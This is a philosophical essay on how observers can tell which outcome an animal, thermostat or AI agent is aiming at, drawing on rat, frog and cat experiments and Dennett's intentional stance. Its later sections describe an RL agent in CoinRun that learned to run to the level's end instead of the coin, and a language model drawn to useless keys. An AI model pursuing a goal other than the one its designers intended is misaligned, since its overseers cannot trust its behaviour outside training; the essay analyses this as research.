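Repetition alone doesn't explain the change. Adams gave other rats 50 rewards for one press each and then 50 more for an average of nine presses each, or about 500 presses in total. Rats that did this in two days still passed the devaluation test, but rats that took ten days did not. In another experiment, rats that had received many free pellets failed the test although they had earned only about 100, so exposure to the food also seems to matter.

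Dickinson suggested that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A rat that always presses at the same high rate never finds out what would happen if it pressed less. In 1983, he and his colleagues compared rats rewarded according to how many times they pressed with rats whose next reward became available only after a certain time. Pressing faster brought the first group more food but made little difference for the second. As Dickinson's proposal predicts, the first group was sensitive to devaluation and the second wasn't. His proposal might also explain some conflicting results that Nelson reports. Colwill and Rescorla trained each rat on several responses and rewards, and their rats remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training, perhaps because switching between tasks kept varying how often they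 made each response.

Habits don't necessarily erase the representation of the outcome. Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, found that rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the frontal cortex were insensitive to the food's value even after little training. According to Nelson, rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area remained sensitive despite long training. In another experiment, researchers temporarily inactivated the infralimbic area in overtrained rats, and the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. If they became sensitive at once, they must have kept a representation of the food that hadn't been controlling their pressing. So an animal can represent an outcome, and behave in a way that reliably produces it, without the representation causing the behaviour.

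Failing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an act is a habit either. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sucrose solution. Some rats became ill immediately afterwards, and the controls six hours later. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less than the controls did, but the first action just as often. A second experiment showed that rats performed the first action less if they had tasted the sucrose again after their illness. Balleine and colleagues conclude that rats must taste the sucrose and discover that they no longer like it before their dislike affects actions far removed from the reward. A rat that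 hasn't tasted it again may still be working for the sucrose because it remembers liking it.

Researchers also disagree about what a habit is. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, propose that animals choose among whole sequences of actions to attain goals, then carry them out less flexibly than if they decided at every step. If this is right, a rat could choose a sequence to get food without reconsidering the food's value at each press.

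### Changing what pressing does

The second test changes the link between the act and the food instead of the food's value. Nelson describes a version that Dickinson and three colleagues reported in 1998:

1. Rats learned to press two levers for pellets. One group earned 120 rewards on each lever and the other 360.
2. The experimenters then also gave the rats free sucrose solution about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets.
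3. The experimenters compared how often the rats pressed each lever.

The rats with less training pressed less on the lever that lost them sucrose than on the other lever. Those with more training pressed both levers at similar rates and so lost sucrose. They failed to adjust to the change in what pressing did, just as the overtrained rats in 1982 failed to adjust to the change in the food's value.

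Dickinson requires an act to pass both kinds of test. The argument for the second requirement is that wanting a pellet doesn't explain why a rat presses a lever unless the rat has some grasp that pressing produces pellets. If it wanted the pellet but pressed only because the lever triggered pressing, it wouldn't be pressing to get the pellet.

Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict, and that an animal needs to be able to learn what its actions cause only if it reasons in the form "if I did this, I would get that". Suppose a jay wants a nut and remembers where it buried one. Its desire and memory could explain why it flies there, even if it would never learn that staying away from a perch makes nuts appear.

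The objection seems right that an animal may fail the test because it can't learn a new and rather unnatural causal link, not because its present behaviour has no goal. But passing is still good evidence of a goal, so we can keep the test if we don't treat it as a requirement. Butterfill argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. If so, we shouldn't expect any single test to detect them all.

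### Detours without a plan

Many animals can't take part in tests like these, so researchers must judge them by how intelligent their behaviour looks. Piping plovers pretend to have an injured wing when a predator comes near, which draws the predator away from their young. Okasha reports that Carolyn Ristau, who studied them, thought only a desire to lead the intruder away could explain how precisely the birds adjust the display to its position and movements.

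The spider *Portia* is a warning against such arguments, because its long detours look planned but follow a simple rule about horizontal lines. Okasha takes the case from Louise Barrett (2011), who argues that simple mechanisms can produce complex behaviour by exploiting regularities in the environment. The lines the spider sees are presumably often edges it can walk along, so following them usually leads somewhere useful. Explaining the route by the spider's beliefs about the terrain would miss both the rule and the conditions in which it fails.

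An experimenter could tell a planner from a follower of such a rule by breaking the regularity. If the clearest horizontal lines led away from the prey, a spider that planned its route should ignore them, while one that used the rule should follow them and get lost. Adding more ordinary obstacles would not separate the two, because the rule would get the spider around many of those.

The rule explains how the spider steers, but not what starts the detour or keeps the spider moving while the prey is out of sight, so it doesn't settle whether the spider represents its prey. Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, argues that navigating insects and spiders have a psychology of beliefs, desires and planning that is like ours in basic respects. The experiments count against planning in this case, but the spider could still have a lasting state that represents the prey and keeps the rule active. A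 version of the devaluation test would be more informative. If a spider abandoned the detour after eating its fill halfway round, its walking would depend on more than the lines in front of it.

### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can examine the inside of an artificial system much more directly than the inside of a spider. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with an attempt to read the internal states of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model was given a grid as text, with letters marking its position and a goal square, and had to reach the goal one step at a time by the shortest route. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like.

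The model chose worse moves as the grids became larger and more crowded with walls, but rotating a grid, reflecting it or exchanging the start and the goal made no significant difference. The model always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to unlock a door on its way. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

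The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers what each square contained. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares, and its predictions of the model's position and the goal's position were on average less than two squares off. It was much less accurate about walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the moves the model made.

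| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Bad moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column shows that, on average, over half of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been correct. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but had a slightly wrong idea of where things were. It is hard to distinguish this from a lack of effort by observing behaviour alone.

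It is hard to know how impressive the figure is, however, because a map with random errors would also justify some bad moves. The real grid also predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map in almost every condition, which is odd if the decoded map shows what the model believed. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred representation to a single position. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but more candidates also make any move more likely to count as good.

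The researchers also looked for plans in the model's activations. A decoder predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases from activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning, compared with about 0.1% by chance. With activations recorded after the reasoning, it was better at predicting the first move (66% instead of 42%) but worse at predicting sequences of five or more.

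To test whether such states control the model's behaviour, the researchers moved the goal or the model's position to make a second version of a grid with different best moves, then copied activations from one version into the other. Copying a single layer, one stage in the model's processing, never changed its move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did change the move, both at the text describing the grid and just before the answer. But the first is much like showing the model the other grid, and the second is much like giving it the answer, so neither isolates a state that represents the goal. The researchers say that establishing a causal link remains an open problem. Their results also come from one model in a simple, fully visible world. When they hid part of the grid, this model and stronger ones did badly, so they left that case for later work.

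### Whether decoding finds the goal

A better probe that found the goal square every time would show that the model has information about where the goal's letter is. But the model also has information about where the walls are, and walls aren't its goal. To show that a state is the goal, we have to know what the state does as well as what it is about.

A digital thermostat stores two numbers, the setting and the latest temperature reading. When the room is at the set temperature of 20 °C, both numbers are 20, so someone who decoded them couldn't tell which was the setting. If we change the setting to 22, the heater warms the room to 22 °C and keeps it there. If we change the reading to 22 instead, the heater stays off until the next measurement replaces the false number, and then the room returns to 20 °C. We can tell which state is the goal by changing each one and watching where the system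 ends up.

That is a version of James's test in which the experimenter interferes inside the system instead of building a wall outside it. Decoding changes the question from which of a system's outcomes is its goal to which of its inner states has the role of a goal. The answer still depends on what the system would do in other circumstances.

Once we have found a goal, we still have to interpret it. In reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, researchers usually represent a goal by assigning a number to each possible experience. But a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. A falcon that valued a catch at 1 and a miss at 0 would have the same preferences as one that valued them at 8 and 5, and would make the same choices, even between gambles. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that such numbers get their meaning from the preferences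 over ways of behaving that they express. If so, we can learn the falcon's goal from the numbers only if we also know how it uses them to choose.

Examining the inside of a system can still settle questions that its outward success leaves open. A rat that presses because it wants the pellet and a rat that presses from habit get the same pellets, and the experiments on the infralimbic area suggest that a habitual rat can also represent the pellet. The two rats differ in whether that representation controls the pressing. If we could alter the representation directly, as we altered the thermostat's setting, only the rat that wants the pellet would change what it does.

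## Which outcome is the goal

An experimenter can change a thermostat's setting directly, but can usually change only the surroundings of a cat at a mousehole. Even if we accept that the cat has some goal, its crouch fits many other goals as well as it fits the one given in Step 4, catching a mouse.

Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. He raised it against a version of Braithwaite's theory on which behaviour is directed at an outcome if it would lead there in some range of field conditions. In some of those conditions, a mouse comes out and a crouching cat catches it. In others, as Tugby reports Scheffler's point, a bowl of cream is within the cat's range and the same crouch leads to the cream. This version of the theory therefore implies that the cat's behaviour is directed at both the mouse and the cream.

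One reply is that the bowl would give the cat a new goal, just as the owner's salmon would. If so, we learn from offering cream what can tempt the cat, but very little about what it was doing before. Another reply is that the cat has a single broader goal, such as getting something good to eat. This reply is weaker because, although it fits every trial, it doesn't explain why the cat is waiting at a hole in the wall, where it wouldn't find cream.

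We learn more by changing something that matters only if the cat is after a mouse. If we plug the hole, a cat waiting for a mouse should scratch at the plug or eventually leave, while a cat hoping for cream has no reason to do either. Plugging the hole also doesn't tempt the cat with food, so it can't give the cat a goal that way. But we still won't know whether the cat wants to eat the mouse or only play with it.

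### Three ways to confuse outcomes

Two outcomes may always occur together in the conditions we have observed. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C also keeps its own metal strip at 20 °C. We could separate the two by putting a small candle under the thermostat to make the strip 8 °C warmer than the room. The heating then stays off until the room has cooled to 12 °C, because the strip is above 20 °C until then. As a result, the strip stays at its usual temperature while the room gets colder. Wright's lamps were meant to separate light from oxygen for plankton in the same way.

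In other cases, one outcome leads to the next. A falcon catches a pigeon, carries it to the nest and feeds its chicks, and the flock has one pigeon fewer. The falcon's goal could be any of these outcomes, and the ones after it are only consequences. We can test whether a later outcome is the goal by bringing it about ourselves. If we feed the chicks by hand and the falcon stops hunting, it was probably hunting to feed them. The experimenter did the same kind of test on Russell's rabbit, which made no extra blood cells after a transfusion. If the falcon keeps hunting, either catching pigeons matters to it for some other reason, or it hasn't noticed that the chicks are full.

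Finally, an agent may pursue one outcome as a means to another. A falcon often climbs before it dives, and it will make up for a downdraught that pushes it lower, so gaining height passes the usual tests for a goal. Both gaining height and catching the pigeon are goals, but the falcon pursues the first only for the sake of the second. We can test which outcome depends on the other by breaking the connection between them. The falcon should stop climbing if climbing no longer helps it catch anything, but it should still want to catch pigeons if it can no longer climb. Outcome devaluation tests the same dependence by making the end less valuable to the agent.

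These remedies all require the experimenter to have two candidate goals in mind. For example, the candle test makes sense only to someone who has already considered that the goal might involve the strip.

### Testing for a controlled variable

William Powers turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure. His *perceptual control theory* holds that organisms act to keep certain perceptions at values that they set themselves. A driver, for example, turns the wheel to keep the car looking centred in its lane. A quantity that a system protects from disturbances in this way is a *controlled variable*. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, describes how to find one:

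1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Choose a disturbance, and work out how much it would change the variable if the system did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance and compare the actual change with the expected one.
4. If the variable changes as much as expected, drop the guess and try another. If it changes much less, try other disturbances until you are convinced that the system resists all of them.

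Most experiments in psychology look for something that affects behaviour. This one looks for a variable on which a disturbance has surprisingly little effect.

Marken's example is a beaver building a dam, possibly to get rid of the noise of flowing water. To test this, we could play the sound of water through a loudspeaker. If the noise near the beaver gets louder and stays that way, the beaver isn't controlling it. But if the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until it is quiet, it may be controlling the noise. Marken notes that nobody has systematically run this test on dam-building, although observations suggest that beavers may control the noise of water along with other things.

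The comparison in step 3 can be numerical. In one of Powers's demonstrations, a person watched four cursors move up and down a screen, each under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. The person picked one cursor and held it still. Suppose the disturbance alone would give each cursor's position a variance of 9 cm², and the handle alone would do the same. For the three ignored cursors, the two should be nearly unrelated, so their variances add to about 18 cm². If the chosen cursor has a variance of 0.18 cm², the handle must be cancelling its disturbance almost exactly.

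Powers also checked that the person could perceive the variable. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard stopped the person from controlling it, while covering the others made no difference. This check helps distinguish an agent from the marble, which resists a push up the side of its bowl but has no senses that we could block.

In another version, the person kept two cursors level with each other while both wandered. The difference in their heights hardly changed, but an observer who tested the cursors one at a time would find only that these two were somewhat steadier than expected, and might accept that as the answer. The procedure can reject a wrong guess about the goal, but the observer has to think of the right one.

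The choice of variable also affects whether a system seems to have a goal at all. Nagel thought that the knee jerk lacks persistence, and it does if we take the target to be a raised foot. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on honey bees, describes the kick as a side effect. The doctor's hammer stretches a thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts, which undoes the stretch. On this description, the reflex does compensate for a disturbance, so Nagel's use of it against Mayr depended on which outcome he took to be the target.

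### A knot and two kangaroos

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) applied perceptual control theory to a case in which they knew the goal. Two people stood at a whiteboard, each with a pen in one loop of a figure-eight rubber band. The demonstrator moved his pen around, and the volunteer had been told to keep the knot in the middle of the band over a dot on the board. Viewers watched a 32-second video and tried to guess the volunteer's instructions.

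None of the 102 people in the first study guessed correctly. In the second, where the description of the video mentioned the knot, 26 of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before (13%) guessed correctly. In a third study, 5 of the 40 people told to watch the knot closely gave the right answer, as did 4 of the 39 told to watch the volunteer's pen, so watching the knot barely helped. Many thought the volunteer was copying the demonstrator, doing the opposite, or drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing.

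Willett and colleagues then built a computer model designed only to keep the knot over the dot as the volunteer saw it. They gave it the demonstrator's movements and adjusted its settings to fit the video. The model drew the kangaroos too, and its pen movements accounted for 97% of the variance in the volunteer's, with a typical error of 3% of their range. They conclude that the drawing and the mirroring were side effects of keeping the knot over the dot.

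The drawing was certainly a side effect, because if the demonstrator had moved differently, the volunteer would have drawn a different picture and kept the knot in the same place. The evidence that mirroring was also a side effect is weaker. When the two halves of the band are alike, the knot lies midway between the pens, so it stays over the dot only if the volunteer's pen mirrors the demonstrator's. A model built only to mirror the other pen would therefore have made almost the same movements and fitted the video about as well. The model that keeps the knot over the dot shows that mirroring can happen without anyone aiming at it, but we know the volunteer wasn't aiming at it only because we know his instructions.

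An experimenter who didn't know them could make the volunteer's half of the band twice as stiff. Assume that each half pulls in proportion to its length, and that the demonstrator's pen is 12 cm to the right of the dot. The two possible goals now call for different movements:

| Goal | Volunteer's pen | Knot |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the knot over the dot | 6 cm to the left of the dot | Over the dot |
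| Mirror the other pen | 12 cm to the left of the dot | 4 cm to the left of the dot |

The model's typical error was 3% when it held the knot about 32 pixels to one side of the dot, and 7% when it held the knot exactly over the dot. Willett and colleagues attribute this to the volunteer seeing the board at an angle, so that the knot looked aligned when it wasn't. They infer that he was controlling a perception and not the knot's actual position. But he may have wanted the knot to be over the dot and misjudged where it was. If he moved the knot after seeing the board from the front, that would suggest he cared about more than how it looked from where he stood.

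### Flies and small dark things

Philosophers have argued about a similar question for decades, using the example of a frog that flicks its tongue at passing flies. Suppose that every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's pond is a fly. The frog's goal might be to catch flies, or to catch small, dark, moving things. Both hypotheses predict each strike equally well, so observing more successful strikes wouldn't help us choose between them.

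Now suppose we flick small dark pellets past the frog, and it strikes at three out of three. If the frog is after small, dark, moving things, let the probability of each strike be 0.9. If it is after flies, let it be 0.1, to allow for the occasional mistake. Assuming that the strikes are independent, the evidence favours small dark things by

(0.9 / 0.1)³ = 729 to 1

After three pellets, someone who initially thought flies were 100 times as likely to be the goal as small dark things should think small dark things are about 7 times as likely as flies, a change that a thousand flies could not produce.

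The obvious objection is that the strikes at pellets may be errors. A frog that wants flies but can't tell them from pellets will also strike with a probability of 0.9. The ratio between this hypothesis and small dark things is 1, and it stays at 1 however many pellets we use. The 729 to 1 counts only against a frog that wants flies *and* can usually recognise them. To go further, we have to look at what the frog does after it has caught a pellet:

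| Hypothesis | Strikes at pellets? | After catching some pellets |
|---|---|---|
| It wants flies and can recognise them | Rarely | Not applicable |
| It wants flies but mistakes pellets for them | Yes | Spits them out, or strikes at them less if it can learn the difference |
| It wants small, dark, moving things | Yes | Goes on striking as before |

Barandiaran and Rama's requirement that behaviour end differently after success and failure helps identify which outcome is the goal. If the frog treats a pellet in its mouth the same way it treats a fly, our only reason to call the strike a mistake is that we wouldn't want to eat a pellet ourselves.

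Real frogs change their behaviour after bad experiences. In *Bombardiers and assassins*, 15 of 20 frogs attacked a bombardier beetle, which sprays its attackers with hot chemicals. Of another 23 frogs that first met an assassin bug, which can stab a frog in the mouth, only 5 attacked the beetle. The others may have been full, particularly as all five frogs that had swallowed the bug then ignored the beetle. *Mimicry between adult rove beetles and assassin bug nymphs with unequal defenses* describes a check for fullness in a similar experiment. After meeting young assassin bugs, 14 of 24 frogs ignored rove beetles, but nearly all of those 14 then ate mealworms.

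So the results of a frog's earlier meals affect which insects it strikes at, and this makes it more plausible that some of its strikes are mistakes. But someone who thinks frogs are after small moving things could reply that they also want to avoid pain. Harmless, tasteless pellets would be a better test, since a frog's only reason to avoid them would be that they aren't food. The mealworms also suggest that "flies" was too narrow, because a mealworm is a beetle larva.

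The frog's evolutionary history doesn't obviously settle which outcome is its goal. If every small dark thing in its ancestors' ponds was a fly, natural selection favoured catching small dark things exactly as much as it favoured catching flies. One could answer that catching them helped only because they were nutritious, so the frog's inner state represents food. *How Frogs See the World* objects to a theory of roughly this kind, by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, because it leaves out being small, dark and moving. The paper proposes judging such theories by whether they fit the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour, rather than by intuitions about frogs. This test is sensible for goals too. We need to mention what a pellet looks like to explain why a frog strikes at it, and we may need to mention food to explain why the frog later stops.

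There may also be no single right answer. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* considers a theory defective if it allows several contents for an inner state when science and common sense allow only one. For example, we might disagree about whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, but we tend to assume that they don't represent all of these. That assumption is reasonable for a person, who can usually tell us that a pellet isn't what she wanted, but less secure for a frog. If a frog could never learn to treat flies and pellets differently, its behavior wouldn't show that it was after one rather than the other, and perhaps nothing else about it would either.

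### The coin at the end of the level

The designers of an artificial agent choose what it is rewarded for, but they may not know its goal. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported a well-known example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Throughout training, the coin lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end anyway.

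During training, reaching the coin always meant reaching the end, just as catching a small dark thing in the pond always meant catching a fly. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but rewards for reaching the end would have been identical, so neither the rewards nor a perfect record could show which outcome it had learned to pursue. Moving the coin separated the two outcomes, as flicking a pellet did for flies and small dark things.

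The result is strong evidence that the agent's goal was not the coin, but it doesn't establish that the goal was the end of the level. The levels run from left to right, so the agent may have learned only to keep going right. A level that ended on the left would separate these two possibilities, though others would remain. The agent may also never have learned to notice the coin, because it never needed to. That would explain the behaviour, and the behaviour wouldn't be a mistake, because an agent that can't notice coins could hardly be trying to get one.

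Later work has found weaker attractions that are harder to classify. The language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* sometimes collected a key when there was no door to open. In grids with two equally short paths to the goal square and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. We would expect about half if the key made no difference and the model had no other reason to prefer that path. The key also didn't seem to help the model, which reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in identical grids without a key.

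But the model usually left the key alone in the grids where the door was missing, so it seems to prefer a path with a key only when that path is no longer than the alternative. "Means" doesn't describe the key well, because it opens nothing in these grids, and "end" seems too strong, because the model usually ignores it. Perhaps we should describe how much the model will give up for a key instead of asking whether keys are one of its goals.

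### What well-chosen experiments could recover

If we could design as many experiments as we liked, we might be able to work out an agent's goals completely. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* study this problem mathematically. They try to infer the numerical rewards an agent is acting to obtain from its behaviour.

Chosen experiments can tell us how much a cat values a mouse, which we could not learn just by watching it eat whatever it finds. Suppose the cat values cream at 1, an empty bowl at 0, and a mouse at some unknown *v* in between. We offer it a choice between a mouse and a box that contains cream with probability *p* and is otherwise empty. If the cat always chooses the option with the higher expected value, it will take the box when *p* is greater than *v*. We start with a *p* of 0.5. If the cat takes the mouse, *v* is at least 0.5, and we try 0.75 next. Each choice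 halves the remaining range, so after ten choices we know *v* to within about a thousandth.

Amin and Singh proved a much more general result in 2016. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* summarises it, behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if four assumptions hold:

- The environment is fully observable.
- Being goal-directed means choosing whatever is best by the agent's own values.
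- The agent generalises perfectly to new environments.
- The observer can design environments and test the agent in them.

The cat experiment relies on similar assumptions. The cat has to understand the boxes, choose perfectly, and want the same things in our laboratory as at home. The frog might fail the first condition by misidentifying pellets. The researchers who tested the language model doubt that Amin and Singh's assumptions hold for agents like theirs. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that what we can infer about an agent's goals is strictly limited when its model of the world differs from the real one, or when conditions change.

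Wrong assumptions about how an agent chooses can be just as damaging, a problem Skalse and Abate studied in 2023. Suppose the cat now underestimates its chances, treating a probability of *p* as *p*². If it values a mouse at 0.49, it will switch to the box when *p* reaches 0.7, because 0.7² is 0.49. An observer who assumes the cat judges chances correctly will conclude that the cat values a mouse at 0.7. More trials of the same kind will only make the observer more confident in this wrong value.

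We might hope to expose the error by making both options risky. Suppose one box contains a mouse with probability *q*, and the other contains cream with probability *p*. The cat chooses the cream when

*p*² > 0.49*q*²

which is true exactly when *p* > 0.7*q*. A cat that valued a mouse at 0.7 and judged chances perfectly would make every one of these choices in the same way. The two cats have different goals, but the error made by one of them hides the difference. Boxes that could contain either a mouse or cream might tell them apart, but an observer who had never suspected an error would have little reason to try them.

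Similarly, a frog that wants flies but mistakes pellets for them makes the same strikes as a frog that has a different goal and makes no mistake. If we set no limit on errors, we could even say that a cat that regularly catches mice wants them to escape and always picks the worst way of letting them. This is implausible, but no record of the cat's catches rules it out. To reject it, we have to assume that the cat is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

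## Goals as an interpreter's best prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of having a goal centres on the assumption that an agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. An observer who adopts the *intentional stance* towards a system treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. On this account, a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as rationally pursuing that goal predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

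Dennett described two alternatives. In the *physical stance*, an observer predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, the observer assumes that each part will do what it is for, as most of us do when we set an alarm clock without knowing whether it contains springs or quartz. Either stance works for a thermostat, but nobody can predict a falcon's next turn by calculating what its molecules will do.

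This gives step 3 a different standard, which is how well anyone could predict the falcon's behavior without mentioning a goal. The falcon doesn't need an inner representation of the catch or a minimum level of plasticity or persistence.

### One goal instead of many movements

In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who predict what people do by physics alone, without knowing that people want things. An Earthling predicts that a man who has left his car to buy a bottle in a shop will get back in. To a Martian, who has to chart every possible turn in the man's path, the Earthling's success looks like magic. Dennett attributes this success to patterns in human affairs that survive most interference, "absorbing physical perturbations".

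The falcon's chase has the same feature. Suppose a pigeon can dodge in any of four directions at each of ten moments. It then has 4¹⁰ possible flights, or about a million, and the falcon must fly a different path to catch it on each one. Describing the falcon's movements path by path would take about a million descriptions, but "the falcon is trying to catch the pigeon" covers them all. If the pigeon never dodged, "the falcon flies in a straight line" would predict the falcon's movements just as well. So on Dennett's account, success despite perturbations supports attributing a goal because simpler descriptions no longer predict what the agent does.

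One equation describes the marble from every starting point and after every push, and it predicts the marble's speed as well as its resting place, so attributing a goal adds nothing. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make a similar point about a falling stone. Someone who thinks the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The paper treats the thermostat as a borderline case because "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room close to the setting".

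A falcon might also follow some simple rule, as *Portia* does on its detours. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that we are still justified in explaining behavior by wants when this groups together things that a chemical explanation would leave separate, such as all the ways an animal gets food. He thinks this is a better justification than our ignorance of the chemistry, which would no longer excuse us once we had learned it. By this standard, one hunting technique is weak evidence that a falcon wants food, because a single mechanism might produce it. The evidence is stronger if the falcon chases pigeons, waits near a roost and steals from other birds, since those activities may have little in common except that they all provide food.

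### Whether the pattern is real

How useful a prediction is depends on who uses it. If the Martians can predict a falcon perfectly by physics, they gain nothing by attributing goals to it, so the falcon seems to have a goal for us but not for them. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief that suggest two views of goals. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact that observers make educated guesses about. On the other, it is more like having style, which depends on who is judging. The second view is close to Okasha's projectivism.

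Dennett wanted a position between these. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates it with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program printed them all as a row of black bars, with more random noise in some than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Someone who notices the bars can instead send a short rule and a list of exceptions. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

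We can calculate how much the bars save. If noise flips a proportion *p* of the dots at random, the most efficient list of exceptions takes on average 900 × H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Dots flipped by noise | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

The rule itself adds a few bits. At 25% noise, the bars still save well over 100 bits, but at 50% they save nothing, so there is no longer a pattern, even though the program started from the same bars. These figures don't depend on who is looking. If the Martians never thought of the falcon's goal, they would miss a real pattern in its behaviour, even though their predictions would be just as good.

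Dennett also uses the Game of Life, a grid world like Lenia but simpler, in which each cell is on or off depending on how many of its neighbours were on a moment before. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of such cells. An observer could then predict its next move by updating trillions of cells, or by asking which move would be best. The shortcut is riskier, because the program may play badly and stray cells may drift in and break the computer. But it saves an enormous amount of work, and whether it succeeds isn't a matter of taste. Nobody gets rich by betting on the patterns astrologers find, for example. Dennett makes the same reply to the philosopher Richard Rorty, whom he takes to hold that such patterns are only in the eyes of their beholders.

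This answers the objection that goals are just projections, but the definition is very broad. "The marble wants to be at the bottom" is shorter than a list of all the marble's positions, so it captures a real pattern too. We can deny that the marble has a goal only by adding that the equation is a better description, and then the result depends on which descriptions we compare. Millhouse (2021) objects that it is unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes a stricter test. A system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could compute the interpretation under which the system has that pattern. This test would count against interpretations that need many ad hoc assumptions.

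Dennett accepts that two patterns can be equally real. Suppose Jones thinks a falcon wants food, and Brown thinks it wants to keep other birds off its cliff. They usually make the same predictions. When their predictions differ, each is right about half the time, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would help him predict better. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which of them is right, and they can choose between the interpretations on practical grounds.

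That conclusion seems premature if they have only watched the bird. The rats that pressed a lever from habit were as successful as those that wanted food, and experiments on the rats' brains helped to show what controlled the pressing. Dennett regards using such evidence as a move to the physical or design stance, which gives observers better predictions but requires much more calculation. He also denies that a pattern in behaviour needs a matching structure in the brain, since birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. This is a good reason not to require an inner representation, but it doesn't justify ignoring one that would settle the dispute between Jones and Brown.

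### How people attribute goals

Dennett's account also fits much of what psychologists have found about ordinary judgements. Fritz Heider, in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), held that reaching one end by varied means is the mark of *personal causation*, in which someone brings about an outcome intentionally. A person can shelter from falling rocks because they won't change course to hit him, but if an enemy is throwing the rocks, he has to expect the enemy to come round the shelter. This is close to James's contrast between Romeo and the iron filings, but Heider used it to explain how people understand one another. He also required that the person keep the end constant, which seems to exclude the marble, because its resting place depends on the bowl.

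Infants make a similar distinction before they can talk. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to approach a large circle, repeating it until the infants lost interest. They then removed the barrier and showed two new scenes, one in which the small circle made the same jump through empty space and one in which it went straight to the large circle.

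The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, which no longer had a purpose, than at the straight path, which they had never seen before. If they had noticed only the movement, the straight path should have surprised them more. Another group had first watched the same jump with the barrier off to one side, where it blocked nothing. These infants showed no such difference, so the first group's reaction wasn't just a liking for jumps. The first group apparently expected the circle to take the most direct route available to its target.

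Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum gave a mathematical model of such expectations in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Planning starts from a goal and finds a good route to it. Inverse planning starts from the route and works back to the goal with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The model assumes that people usually choose efficient routes but sometimes make mistakes. In a simplified version, the probability of taking a route of length *L* is proportional to e^(−*L*/2). Suppose a woman who must be going to either a café or a bank leaves her house and turns north.

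| Destination | Length if she turns north | Length if she turns east | Chance that she turns north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 10 | 14 | 88% |
| Bank | 16 | 10 | 5% |

If we thought the two destinations equally likely beforehand, we should now be about 95% sure that she is going to the café. But suppose the long northern route to the bank went round a wall, and someone has opened a gate in it that cuts the route to 10. A woman going to the bank is then equally likely to turn either way, so we should be only 64% sure of the café. The same movement is weaker evidence once the obstacle has gone, just as the infants interpreted the jump differently after the barrier disappeared.

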